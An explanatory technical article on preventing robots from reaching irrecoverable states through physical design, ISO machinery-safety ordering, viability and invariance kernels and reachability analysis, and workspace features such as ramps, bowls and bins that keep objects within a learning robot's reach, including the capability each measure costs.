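# Designing robots and workspaces so that irrecoverable states cannot be reached, and what this costs in capability

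## What an irrecoverable state is and how design can rule it out

An irrecoverable state is a situation that a robot cannot undo by its own actions, such as a broken glass, an injured person, or a part that has rolled out of its reach. One way to keep robots out of such states is to improve the controller, the software that decides how the robot moves. Another, long established in machinery safety, is to change the robot's body or surroundings so that the bad outcome cannot happen whatever the controller does.

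*When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* (Zhang and Weihs, 2023) describes a simple case. A simulated robot with a telescoping arm stands at a table, learning by trial and error to put an apple on a plate. In one trial, the arm pushes the apple off the table. The robot's base cannot turn during training, so the arm can no longer reach the apple and the robot cannot keep practicing with it.

There are at least three remedies. The first is a better controller, which would not have pushed the apple so far, but a learning robot starts with a bad one. The second is a person who puts the apple back, as long as somebody is there and willing. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), a review of laboratory experience, mentions two projects in which people reset the scene by hand after each trial and stopped when their backs began to hurt. The third is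 a rim around the table. If the rim is higher than the arm can lift or toss the apple, it works with any controller, including one that moves at random.

### Definitions

A *state* is a full description of the robot and the things around it at one moment, including joint angles, speeds and the positions of objects. An *action* is a command to the motors. A *policy* is the learned or programmed rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it senses. A *reset* returns the robot and its objects to a starting arrangement, and a person, a device or the robot itself can carry it out.

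Call the set of starting arrangements *I*. A state is recoverable if at least one policy leads from it back to *I*, and irrecoverable if none does. A state is *unreachable by construction* if no sequence of commands, starting from *I*, ever leads into it. So recoverability needs only one way back, while unreachability by construction needs every way in to be closed. (Control theorists have exact tools for questions of this kind, the viability kernel and the invariance kernel.)

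Researchers differ on how likely a return must be for a state to count as recoverable. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, count two states as connected if some policy has a non-zero chance of getting from one to the other, and call a state reversible if it is in the same connected part of the system as the starting states. Under that definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of return is enough. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use a stricter standard. They call a system ergodic if, from any state, some policy reaches any other state with probability one, or, informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Many theoretical guarantees for learning by exploration assume this property, but most physical machines lack it. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot recover on its own.

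Once a robot enters an irrecoverable state, every state it reaches afterwards is also irrecoverable until help comes from outside. If it could get home from a later state, it could have got home from the earlier one by passing through the later one. Whether a state is irrecoverable also depends on the robot's body. A robot that cannot turn has no way to retrieve the apple on the floor, but for one that can turn and reach down, the dropped apple may be a small nuisance. A designer can therefore either block the robot from reaching such a state or change the robot so that it can get back.

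Some irrecoverable states are part of a robot's job, so design should rule out only the unwanted ones. A robot that welds metal or cuts food, for example, has to do things all day that cannot be undone.

### Three kinds of irrecoverability

The most serious kind of irrecoverable state is harm to people or property, such as a crushed hand, which no reset can undo. ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, covers only some of this harm. A draft revision of the standard (ISO, 2025) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. A smashed vase is therefore irrecoverable in the sense used here but outside the standard's scope, although ISO notes that the same method of assessing risk would work for it.

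Damage to the robot itself is a separate kind of irrecoverable state. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* uses the term "self persistence" for a robot's ability to keep its full range of motion while it works. Falls and collisions threaten this ability, and so does a common method of exploration, adding random noise to the robot's commands. The resulting jerky motion can ruin a gearbox.

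A robot can also lose the ability to continue its task, even though nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. The same review calls this a failure of "task persistence". The apple is one example. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower one, observed in simulation with vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each task began with the objects wherever the last task had left them. Although no single push need look like a mistake, the objects spread out a little more each time, until some lay beyond the arm's reach or off the table.

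The kinds overlap (a dropped glass is both lost property and the end of the task), but they need different remedies, and a measure against one may not help with another. A person can put an apple back in seconds, but a broken leg joint has to be repaired in a workshop. The rim keeps the apple on the table but doesn't protect anyone's fingers, and the arm may even pin them against a hard rim. ISO requires designers to check whether a new protective measure has created a new hazard like this.

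### Near-irreversible states

Zhang and Weihs call a state near-irreversible if recovery from it is difficult but not impossible. In their table task, the apple may end up behind another object or at the limit of the arm's reach. In a home, a cleaning robot may push rubbish into a corner or under a sofa, where its usual tools can barely reach it.

Whether a state belongs in this class depends on the robot's policy as well as its body. A robot near the end of its training may be able to sweep the rubbish out again, while one that still moves almost at random is unlikely to. The class therefore shrinks as the robot learns, and nobody can list all its states in advance for every room and every robot. Zhang and Weihs instead detect that a robot is stuck when the situations it passes through become much less varied than before.

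A rim around a table can keep an apple from falling off, but the apple can still roll against the rim's inside edge or, on a square table, into a corner. The barrier can therefore replace an irrecoverable state with a nearly irreversible one. That is usually a good trade, but keeping the object on the table does not guarantee that the robot can always go on working.

### The order of preference in machinery safety

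ISO 12100 sets a fixed order for choosing between kinds of protection. The designer starts with *inherently safe design*, which the draft revision describes as removing a hazard or reducing its risk by changing the machine's design or operating characteristics, without using guards or protective devices. If that is not practicable or not enough, the designer adds safeguards, which are either guards (physical barriers) or protective devices, such as a light curtain that detects a person or a limiting device that keeps a machine within a set speed or space. The designer then addresses any remaining risk in the information for use, through instructions, warnings and training requirements.

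One simple form of inherently safe design is to make the gap between two moving parts either wide enough for a finger to enter safely or too narrow for it to enter at all, so that the parts cannot crush it. A designer can also limit the driving force until the moving part is harmless, or limit the part's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², by limiting its mass *m* and speed *v*.

ISO gives two reasons for putting design first. Design is the only step that can eliminate a hazard. Features inherent to the machine are also likely to keep working, whereas experience shows that even well-designed safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO (2003) gave this second reason in almost the same words. The draft adds that people may defeat a safeguard because it slows production, is difficult to use, or prevents them from doing a task.

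ISO ranks the safety of a machine above its ability to perform its function, and ranks both above ease of use and cost, so by this ranking it is acceptable to lose capability for the sake of safety. In practice, people have a motive to remove a measure that reduces capability too much. Measures built into the robot's body are harder to remove than most, which is an argument for them, but they also reduce capability all the time, even when no hazard is near.

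ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, has the same three parts. But it excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access (ISO, 2025), so it does not cover a robot in a kitchen.

### How far a measure depends on the controller

The ISO order applies to all kinds of machines. For a robot with a learned policy, whose next action nobody can predict with certainty, it also helps to sort measures by how much they rely on the controller.

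The strongest safeguard is a physical limit that no command can override, such as a rim, a joint that cannot bend any further, or a motor too weak to break a bone. Only a physical limit can make a state fully "unreachable by construction", and only if it can repeatedly withstand the hardest push the motors can give and somebody notices if it cracks or works loose. It also rules out only the states it was designed for, so a rim does not stop the gripper from squashing the apple.

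The next option is a separate safety-rated circuit or monitor. "Safety-rated" means that its makers designed it to a stated level of reliability, and "separate" means that the task policy has no part in its decisions. It measures speed, force or position and cuts the power or applies the brakes when one of them passes a limit. It does this whatever command the policy sends, so the policy alone cannot bring about the bad state. But the design only partly rules out that state by construction, because the protection depends on sensors that read correctly, a well-chosen limit and an arm that can stop in the distance it has left. Software in the monitor adds another weakness, since ISO warns that programmable systems offer new ways to defeat a protective measure unless the designer restricts access to them.

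Some laboratories put a filter between the policy and the motors. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* describes bin-grasping experiments in which software rejected any action that would take the arm outside the space above the bin or break a geometric constraint. The filter works independently of what the robot has learned, but its reliability depends on its geometric model, which does not include loose objects in the scene. The researchers therefore added a force sensor at the end of the arm that stops the arm on impact.

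Forbidding actions one at a time cannot always separate safe plans from unsafe ones. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a small example in which the same action, from the same state, belongs both to a reasonably safe plan and to one that is certain to end in a trap. Forbidding the action would rule out both plans, while allowing it would leave the trap reachable. A physical limit can avoid this problem when it removes the trap itself without blocking the steps that lead towards it.

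The task policy is at the far end of the scale, where the robot avoids the bad state only because its programming or training inclines it to. Xie and colleagues, for instance, penalise a learning program for entering irreversible states and let it call for help when it is stuck. They accept that it will still enter some of them, because it does not know at the start which states are irreversible. This is tolerable when the robot might damage an apple, but much less so when it might injure a hand.

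ISO's ranking differs in places from the scale of dependence. ISO classes a fence bolted to the floor as a guard and ranks it below inherently safe design, with good reason, because anyone with a spanner can remove it. On the scale of dependence, the fence counts as a physical limit because no command from the robot can remove it. ISO's 2010 edition, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) adopts unchanged, ranked control systems higher than the scale does, treating their safe design as part of inherently safe design. The 2025 draft moves those requirements under safeguarding, which brings the standard closer to the distinction drawn here. The revision was still in draft in July 2026, when BSI, the British standards body, published a third version of it.

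### Two levers, and what capability they can cost

A designer can impose physical limits by simplifying the robot's surroundings or changing its body. The surroundings can have rims, bins, fences and floors without stairs. The body can have weaker or lighter arms, joints that stop short of a collision, soft coverings, a low and heavy base, and parts tough enough to survive a fall.

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged research robot built on the principle that "unrecoverable states should be rare", which guided the design of both the robot and its task. The robot's motors are large for its size, so it tolerates clumsy exploration, and the geometry and joint limits of its legs keep them from striking one another. It can also keep walking after rolling onto its back. Its task, walking back and forth, needs little space. When the robot leaves a circle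 on the floor, the rewarded direction reverses to draw it back. This boundary depends on the policy the robot learns, whereas the joint limits are physical constraints. The power cable remained a hazard, and a person occasionally had to untangle it from the legs.

A tighter limit on a robot's motion may prevent some failures but also remove the movement it needs to recover from others. The same robot, for example, needs the full range of its knees, 70 degrees either way, to walk on its back, but in one set of experiments Lupu and colleagues held the knees to a range of 20 degrees.

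Designing out irrecoverable states can reduce a robot's capability in several ways. Some tasks may become impossible. For example, an arm that cannot move objects over the table's rim cannot hand an apple to a person standing beside the table. Limiting the energy of a collision can make the robot slower, and a motor too weak to injure anyone may also be too weak to lift a full pan. The robot can also become less precise, because a joint that yields to a hand may also yield to a stiff drawer.

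The hardest loss to see is the narrower range of environments the robot experiences. Zhang and Weihs point out that carefully building a workspace to prevent irreversible events makes it unlike the places where the robot will later have to work. For example, a robot trained on a table with a rim has had no practice with an open edge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) raises a related worry about recovery: if a set-up always returns the robot to convenient states, the trials run smoothly but leave out the failures the policy most needed to learn from. People who move the robot to another table need to know that it may depend on the rim.

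## Testing whether a bad state can be reached under any controller

If a designer claims that objects cannot fall off a table, the claim must hold for every controller the robot could run, including ones nobody has written yet. Trials cannot establish this, because there are always more controllers to try. Control theory offers a test that needs only a description of the machine and its surroundings, and uses two sets of states called the viability kernel and the invariance kernel.

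### The viability kernel and the invariance kernel

Let *x* be the state, *u* a command, and *U* the set of commands the hardware can carry out. When the robot carries out *u* in state *x*, the next state is *x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*). Let the safe set *K* be the set of all states the designer is willing to accept.

The viability kernel contains the states from which at least one sequence of commands keeps the system in *K* for ever:

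Viab(*K*) = { *x*₀ : ∃ *u*₀, *u*₁, … ∈ *U* such that *x*ₜ ∈ *K* for all *t* ≥ 0 }

The invariance kernel contains the states from which every sequence of commands does so:

Inv(*K*) = { *x*₀ : ∀ *u*₀, *u*₁, … ∈ *U*, *x*ₜ ∈ *K* for all *t* ≥ 0 }

Showing that some controller avoids the bad state (∃, "there exists") is importantly different from showing that every controller does (∀, "for every"). Both ideas come from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. *Viability in State-Action Space* (Heim, 2019) traces his theory to observations of systems such as economies, which keep going without settling into a resting state.

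The invariance kernel, the set of states from which every sequence of commands is safe, lies inside the viability kernel, the set from which at least one sequence is safe. Outside the viability kernel, the robot is bound to fail, even if it has not failed yet. Inside the invariance kernel, it is safe even if its commands are random. A better controller helps only in the states between the two, where some sequences are safe and others are not.

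Let *K* be the set of all states except the bad ones. The bad states are "unreachable by construction" if every starting arrangement in *I* lies in Inv(*K*). A designer can achieve this by shrinking *U*, for example with a weaker motor, or by changing *f*, for example by adding a rim.

Often only a few of the possible command sequences need to be checked. In *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems*, Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn (2012) note that, for systems with two state variables and one input, the invariance kernel is the same whether the input can take any value between two extremes or can only switch between them. The designer of such a system therefore need only consider commands at the two extremes.

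### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a table runs from 0 to 100 cm and an object sits at position *x*. Each push slides the object up to 10 cm either way before it comes to rest, so its new position is *x*′ = *x* + *u*, with *u* between −10 and 10. The safe set *K* is the tabletop.

If the table has no rim, the viability kernel is the whole table, because a controller that leaves the object alone never drops it. The invariance kernel is empty, because a controller that always pushes the object 10 cm to the right eventually drops it from any starting position. An object that starts in the middle of the table falls on the sixth push, and one that starts at the far left edge falls on the eleventh.

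Now suppose that mechanical stops let the hand touch objects only between 15 and 85 cm. When the object is outside that range, *U* contains only the command *u* = 0. The longest push from 85 cm leaves the object at 95 cm, still on the table. The invariance kernel of the tabletop is now the whole tabletop, so no controller can make the object fall.

But the hand cannot reach an object that comes to rest at 90 cm, so the object stays there. The same is true throughout the strips from 5 to 15 cm and from 85 to 95 cm. The restriction has therefore replaced one irrecoverable state with another. The calculation did not reveal this because *K* included those strips. If the designer instead takes *K* to be the positions within the hand's reach, from 15 to 85 cm, the invariance kernel is empty again.

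A state can therefore be viable even if the system can never recover from it. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of a spaceship hovering above the ground, where gravity grows stronger lower down. At one height, the ship can avoid ever crashing, but only by using one particular action. Like the object at 90 cm, it has not failed by the definition of failure in use, but it can never climb back up.

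A sloped rim solves both problems. Suppose the outer 15 cm at each end of the table slopes down towards the middle, so that anything pushed past 85 cm slides back to 85 cm, and anything pushed below 15 cm slides back to 15 cm. The object always comes to rest between 15 and 85 cm, and this range is its own invariance kernel. The robot can also move the object from any resting position to any other, so practice can continue indefinitely. However, the robot can no longer drop waste such as an apple core into a bin beside the table, because the slope returns everything to the middle section.

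| Design | Can an object fall? | Can it be stranded on the table? | Where the robot can leave an object | Can waste go into the bin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare table | Yes | No | 0–100 cm | Yes |
| Hand limited to 15–85 cm | No | Yes | 5–95 cm | No |
| Hand limited, ends sloped | No | No | 15–85 cm | No |

### Worst-case and best-case inputs

Engineers often study the same question with reachability analysis, which calculates where a system can go. *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (2021) notes that reachability and invariance are duals. A state is in the invariance kernel of the set *K* exactly when no commands can take the system out of *K*, and in the viability kernel when at least one sequence of commands keeps the system in *K*.

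*Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2006) showed that the right calculation depends on what the analyst assumes about the input. A worst-case analysis assumes the input will drive the system to an unsafe state if any input can, as a fault or an untrained policy might. A best-case analysis assumes the input will keep the system out of unsafe states if any input can, as a perfect controller would.

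The calculation can run forward from the starting states or backward from the unsafe ones. It can cover a single moment, which gives a "reach set", or all moments up to a time limit, which gives a "reach tube". Combined with the two assumptions about the input, these choices give eight possible calculations.

With worst-case inputs, any of the four calculations can prove safety, although an analyst using reach sets must check every moment up to the time limit. With best-case inputs, only the backward reach tube always gives the right answer. It contains the states from which the system must enter the unsafe set at some point, whatever the controller does. If no starting state lies in this tube, every starting state has a safe course of action.

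Mitchell demonstrates the problem with a point that moves right at one unit per second while a controller steers it up or down at no more than that speed. When the starting region is 8 units tall and the obstacle ahead is 4 units tall, the point can avoid the obstacle from anywhere in the region, but the forward tube still overlaps the obstacle, which is a false alarm. When the starting region is 4 units tall and the obstacle is 8, the forward tube stops short of the obstacle even though a collision is unavoidable from some starting points.

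The forward calculation is wrong because it fixes the commands before choosing a starting point from which they lead to a given place, whereas a real controller can choose its commands to suit its starting point. The backward reach set covers only one moment at a time, so it can miss states from which the system enters the unsafe region and leaves it before that moment.

The claim that a physical limit works under any controller is a worst-case claim, because the limit must hold whatever the robot commands. This makes it easier to check than the claim that a good controller exists. The designer can calculate either forward or backward, and forward is often more convenient. Mitchell found that backward calculations are more prone to numerical instability, especially in systems where different motions converge. The sloped table is such a system, since pushes of many different lengths all leave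 the object at 85 cm.

Simulating individual runs can show that a design is unsafe, because one fall is enough, but it is less useful for proving safety. A proof has to cover every possible run, and a continuous system has infinitely many.

### Counting the safe actions

The two kernels sort states into groups but do not show how careful a controller must be in the states between them. Heim and Spröwitz (2019), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, measured this by determining which actions are safe in each state. They wanted to know how to design a legged robot that could learn more easily on real hardware.

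The simplest model is an 80 kg point mass running on a springy, massless leg one metre long. At the top of each hop, the controller chooses the angle at which the leg next lands. The state at that moment is a single number, the share of the runner's energy that is in height instead of forward speed. The runner fails if its body hits the ground or it starts to move backwards.

Heim and Spröwitz divided the states and landing angles into an 800 by 800 grid and calculated the outcome of each pair. Their algorithm starts with every state-action pair that does not cause immediate failure. It lists the states that still have at least one action, then deletes every pair that leads to a state not on the list. Deleting pairs can leave other states with no actions, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the list stops changing. The remaining pairs are the viable state-action pairs, and their states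 form the viability kernel.

They then compared a straight leg that has a linear spring with a jointed leg that has two segments and a spring at the knee, so its stiffness varies as it bends. Both have the same viable states, so a perfect controller could keep either one running from the same starting conditions. But the jointed leg has a 36% larger set of viable state-action pairs, which leaves a controller more room for error. If the landing angle can be wrong by more than 10.75 degrees either way, no controller can guarantee that the straight leg will keep running. For the jointed leg the limit is 20 degrees.

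In a second test, Heim and Spröwitz used an automatic search to tune the springiness of a more detailed simulated leg. The viable share of the state-action space rose from 0.08 to 0.23, while the viable states stayed almost the same. More than three quarters of the state-action space was still unsafe. The springs were virtual, produced by low-level motor-control software, so the result is evidence about how a body should behave more than about which mechanical parts it needs.

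These results suggest a scale. At one end, each viable state has only one safe action, so a controller that is slightly wrong will fail. At the other end, every available action in a viable state leads to another viable state. No sequence of commands can then leave the viability kernel, which is therefore also the invariance kernel. This second extreme is what "by construction" means, though that is an inference from the definitions, which Heim and Spröwitz do not apply to rims or mechanical stops.

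Being close to this extreme does not guarantee safety. Suppose the object on the bare table can stop only at multiples of 10 cm, and the robot can push it 10 cm left, push it 10 cm right or do nothing. With 11 positions and 3 actions, there are 33 position-action pairs. Only two of them, pushing left at 0 cm and pushing right at 100 cm, cause a fall. So 94% of the pairs are viable, but the invariance kernel is still empty, and a robot that pushes at random will eventually drop the object. A rim that blocks only those two pushes makes falls impossible.

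Software can also confine a robot to viable actions. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that replaces each action a policy proposes with the closest viable one, to keep the robot safe with high probability over a limited period. Such a filter changes no actions when every action is already viable.

### Capability cost as lost goals

The same mathematics can describe the capability a safety measure removes. A goal can be represented as a set of states the robot should reach and any states it must avoid on the way. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) defines a "reach-avoid" set as the states from which a robot can reach a target without failing on the way, even under the worst disturbances. A goal is attainable if the robot's starting states lie in that goal's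 reach-avoid set.

Let *A* be the goals attainable before a safety measure and *A*′ those attainable after it. The capability lost is *A* \ *A*′, the goals in *A* but not *A*′. A measure that only shrinks *U* or the set of possible states cannot add goals, because every route open afterwards was open before. A change to *f* can add goals. For instance, with the hand limited to 15–85 cm, the slope makes it possible to retrieve an object pushed to 90 cm.

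In the final design for the example table, the robot can no longer leave objects in the bin or on 30 of the tabletop's 100 cm. How much this matters depends on the task. A robot that sorts blocks may never need the edges, but one that clears plates needs somewhere to put the scraps.

A plain count of goals is therefore not very informative. Researchers who study side effects, the unintended changes a robot makes while doing its task, have met the same difficulty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that testing whether a change is reversible does not measure the size of the change. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead values what the robot could still achieve in later tasks, so breaking a vase matters because it rules out every future task that needs the vase. A designer can likewise weight each goal that a rim rules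 out by how often and how much people will want it.

Some restrictions make goals slower to reach without making them unreachable. If the longest push on the table falls from 10 cm to 5 cm, the robot can still move an object 40 cm, but needs eight pushes instead of four. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2021) proposes a measure of this slowdown for machines that lose control of some of their motors. It compares the shortest times needed to reach a target before and after the fault, using the target with the worst ratio. In the table example, that ratio is 2.

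A designer can also set in advance how much task performance the robot may lose. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) consider a person who rearranges a robot's surroundings to prevent minor damage. Their method accepts a change only if it lowers the best value the robot can achieve on its task by no more than a fixed amount, called the slack. They call a change "robust" if the damage stays within a tolerance under every policy that meets this limit. This guarantee is weaker than invariance because it covers only policies that do the task nearly as well as possible, which excludes the policies a robot runs at the start of its training.

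All these measures depend on the list of goals. If nobody thought of the bin when drawing up the list, the only apparent loss from sloping the table is some space at the edges.

### Limits of the method

A kernel describes the model, which may leave out a state that matters. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe a robot that must push a box across a room. Its model includes the box and the destination but has no information about a rug in the room, so the robot pushes the box across the rug and dirties it. A calculation with that model would not reveal the problem, because the model has no state for a dirty rug.

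The table example has similar gaps. It records only position, so it cannot show that a glass in the middle of the table has cracked. It also assumes that everything on the slope slides back, but an object at rest stays there if its coefficient of friction is greater than the tangent of the slope's angle. A 20-degree slope returns only objects with a coefficient below about 0.36. A damp sponge might stay where it stopped, out of the hand's reach, which is the trap the slope was supposed to remove.

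Heim argues that a guarantee of safety needs a perfect model, which does not exist, and concludes that robots should also be able to survive occasional failures. Parts also wear, so a model becomes less accurate as the robot ages. A margin allows for some error. On the example table, the longest push stops 5 cm short of the edge, so falls remain impossible as long as no push exceeds 15 cm.

The other limit is computation. The grid for the running leg had 640,000 points for one state variable and one action. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each variable into 100 values gives 10²⁸ points before counting any actions. Heim and Spröwitz report that faster approximate methods for particular classes of system generally reach 6 to 10 dimensions.

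*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a viability kernel approximated on a finite grid may count unsafe states as safe. The paper's own method may count safe states as unsafe, but never the reverse, whatever the size of the grid. Only this kind of error is acceptable in a claim of safety by construction.

Neural networks can handle more dimensions than grid methods by learning an approximate solution. The method of Feng and colleagues works on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, point out that a common way of training such networks penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network may label unsafe states as safe. They trained their network to err towards caution by a set margin. On systems with up to 13 dimensions, it mislabelled fewer unsafe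 states than the two methods they compared it with. However, their mathematical guarantee applies to the exact solution the network approximates. For the network itself, checks at a finite number of points give only a probabilistic guarantee.

Stronger proofs are available when the question is purely geometric. To prove that an arm cannot get from one pose to another, the method in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (Li and Dantam, 2024) finds a closed surface in the space of joint angles that separates the two poses and consists entirely of poses in which the arm would hit something. It works for arms with up to six joints. The method in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) also identifies which obstacles block the way. It took seconds for an arm with four joints and under four minutes for one with five, but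 at a coarse resolution it can miss a narrow gap.

Both groups developed these proofs for planning, where the second pose is one the arm is meant to reach. A designer could instead enter a dangerous pose as the goal and look for proof that the arm cannot reach it. Such a proof would cover every controller, but only if the obstacles do not move or break when the arm hits them. It would not cover objects the arm might throw.

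Simple physical limits often make such computation unnecessary. An object that leaves the hand at speed *v* can rise by at most *v*²/2*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, whatever path it takes. At 1 metre per second that is 5.1 cm. If the hand cannot push any faster and cannot lift or follow the object, a slope that rises 6 cm will keep the object from going over the edge under any controller.

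## Workspaces that keep objects within a learning robot's reach

A robot that learns by trial and error begins with a bad policy and improves it over thousands of attempts. *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015) describes an early system that made 50,000 attempts to pick up objects scattered on a table, in the course of 700 robot hours. If one attempt in a hundred had knocked an object out of reach, someone would have had to retrieve objects 500 times. At that rate of loss and the same 71 attempts an hour, a robot practising with a single object would have about one chance in 5,000 of getting through a twelve-hour night without help.

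A robot has to practise to learn a policy that loses fewer objects, so researchers often change its surroundings to keep objects within reach. Zhang and Weihs note that many studies of "reset-free" learning, in which the robot should practise without outside help, rely on precautions such as boundaries around the table. Even then, researchers commonly reset the scene from time to time.

### Ramps and bowls

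The height limit from the previous section, *h* = *v*²/2*g*, follows from the conservation of energy. An object sliding up a smooth ramp stops when all its kinetic energy, ½*mv*², has become potential energy, *mgh*. Setting the two equal cancels the mass. The height grows with the square of the speed, so an object moving twice as fast climbs four times as high.

The formula holds only for an object that slides without turning. A rolling object also has energy in its rotation, so it climbs higher if it keeps rolling up the ramp.

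| Object | Height it reaches | At 0.5 m/s | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding block | *v*²/2*g* | 1.3 cm | 5.1 cm | 20.4 cm |
| Solid ball, rolling | 7*v*²/10*g* | 1.8 cm | 7.1 cm | 28.5 cm |
| Thin hollow ball, rolling | 5*v*²/6*g* | 2.1 cm | 8.5 cm | 34.0 cm |
| Thin ring rolling on its edge | *v*²/*g* | 2.5 cm | 10.2 cm | 40.8 cm |

A slope 6 cm high, which is enough for a block at 1 metre per second, would therefore let a ball escape.

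The formula uses the object's speed, which can be greater than the hand's. A heavy arm that strikes a light, springy object can send it off at almost twice the arm's speed. An arm limited to 1 metre per second may then need a ramp 20 cm high, even for objects that only slide. Something must also stop the hand from following the object up the ramp or lifting it over.

Friction reduces the height an object reaches on a slope. At angle *θ* and with a coefficient of friction *μ*, an object that starts up the slope at speed *v* rises to *v*²/[2*g*(1 + *μ*/tan *θ*)]. With a slope of 20 degrees and a coefficient of 0.3, that is 2.8 cm at 1 metre per second. A ramp that low would be unwise, because the next object may be more slippery. Much more friction is also a problem, because the object may stay on the slope instead of sliding back.

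Ramps also take up table space. A 20-degree ramp that rises 5.1 cm covers 14 cm of table on each side. A 45-degree ramp of the same height covers only 5 cm and returns objects that would stick on the shallower one, but it obstructs the gripper more.

A similar calculation applies to objects that the robot drops. An object that falls from height *H* bounces back to about *e*²*H*, where *e* is the ratio of its speed just after the bounce to its speed just before. If *e* is 0.5, an object dropped from 20 cm bounces back to about 5 cm.

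In *LEGS* (Fu, Danielczuk and colleagues, 2021), a robot learned to grasp awkwardly shaped objects by picking one up, turning it at random and dropping it so that it landed in a new position. In earlier experiments of this kind, the object had often fallen out of the workspace, and people had spent a lot of time putting it back. Fu and colleagues had the robot drop the object into a bowl whose rim was higher than the object bounced.

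The rim then got in the way of the gripper, so the researchers added two programmed movements. The robot centred the object above the bowl before letting go, and pushed it back towards the middle if it came to rest near the side. A person still had to step in about once in every 100 grasp attempts. The bowl's design does not rule out losing an object, since the arm lifts the object above the rim and could release it anywhere.

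### Bins and tasks that undo themselves

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) gave each of seven robot arms a bin with 4 to 10 objects to practise on. The arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts in some 800 robot hours over four months. Staff swapped the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots alone at night and at weekends.

Dropping the object back into the bin reset the workspace and tested whether the grasp had succeeded. A camera photographed the bin before and after the drop, and a difference between the two pictures meant that the gripper had been holding something. The programmed policy that collected the first data succeeded in 15–30% of its attempts, but a failure usually left the object in the bin for another try. The final policy succeeded in 96% of its attempts to pick up objects it had not been trained on.

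However, some small round objects rolled into the corners and got stuck, because the software limits that kept the gripper from hitting the walls also kept it from reaching the objects. Kalashnikov and colleagues point out that in many of these cases no policy could have succeeded. The example table had the same problem, since an object at 90 cm could not fall but was also beyond the hand's reach.

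This hardly mattered during training, because the robot could pick up something else. It mattered more when a robot had 30 grasp attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects without putting any back. The success rate was 88% over the first 20 attempts but 76% over all 30, and the robot emptied the bin in only two of five trials. Many of the failures involved a small black lock in a corner.

A robot can learn to free objects like this if its limits let it touch them. *Robot Learning of Shifting Objects for Grasping in Cluttered Environments* (2019) describes one that practised in a bin of only 18 by 28 cm, a size chosen so that the walls would often get in the way. It learned to shift objects in about 2,500 attempts over nine hours. With a single object in an easy position, it made 323 picks an hour. When the gripper could not grasp the object where it lay, the robot had to move it first and made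 170 picks an hour, which added about ten seconds per pick but required no human help.

Dropping an object back works because each attempt ends in a good starting state for the next. Moving objects between two bins works for the same reason. In *Good Grasps Only* (2024), one bin starts with thirty small parts and the other with ten. After the robot has moved twenty parts from the fuller bin to the other, the counts are swapped and it can work in the opposite direction.

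The bins could still run empty, because the robot dropped parts it was holding badly and pushed others out while reaching in. Higher walls might prevent the pushing but not the drops, since the robot has to carry every part over them. A tray between the bins would catch the dropped parts, but it would need to be within the arm's reach.

A conveyor belt removes the need for resets by bringing the robot new objects. *Classifying and sorting cluttered piles of unknown objects with robots* (2016) reports 1,743 pickups in four hours of running. People had to clear away missed objects during breaks, and occasionally stopped the machine to free objects jammed between two belts.

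All these arrangements favour tasks that are easy to undo or that use up cheap objects. Cutting, gluing and cracking eggs are hard to undo, so practising them requires someone to keep supplying new materials.

### From laundry to a roll of tape

In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) used imitation learning to try to get robots to practise more useful tasks by themselves. They first trained a policy on demonstrations in which a person operated the robot through the task. The robot then practised alone, and they trained a new policy on the demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts.

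For this to work, the first policy must succeed at least some of the time, a computer must be able to recognise success, the objects must behave the same from one hour to the next, and the reset must be reliable. The researchers started with laundry and simplified the task whenever one of these conditions failed.

Clothes vary so much in shape and in how they lie that the first laundry policy would have needed a very large number of demonstrations, and there was no practical way to return the clothes to arrangements it could handle. The researchers reduced the task to folding one sock, which the robot could easily reset by picking it up and flinging it. But after 250 demonstrations the policy succeeded only about 30% of the time, and automatic checks of the results were not accurate enough. Simple rules based on the sock's shape and area were wrong in around 20% of cases, and a trained classifier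 in about 15%. For instance, a sock folded twice into a Z was hard to tell from one folded in half. A shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction did not solve the problem.

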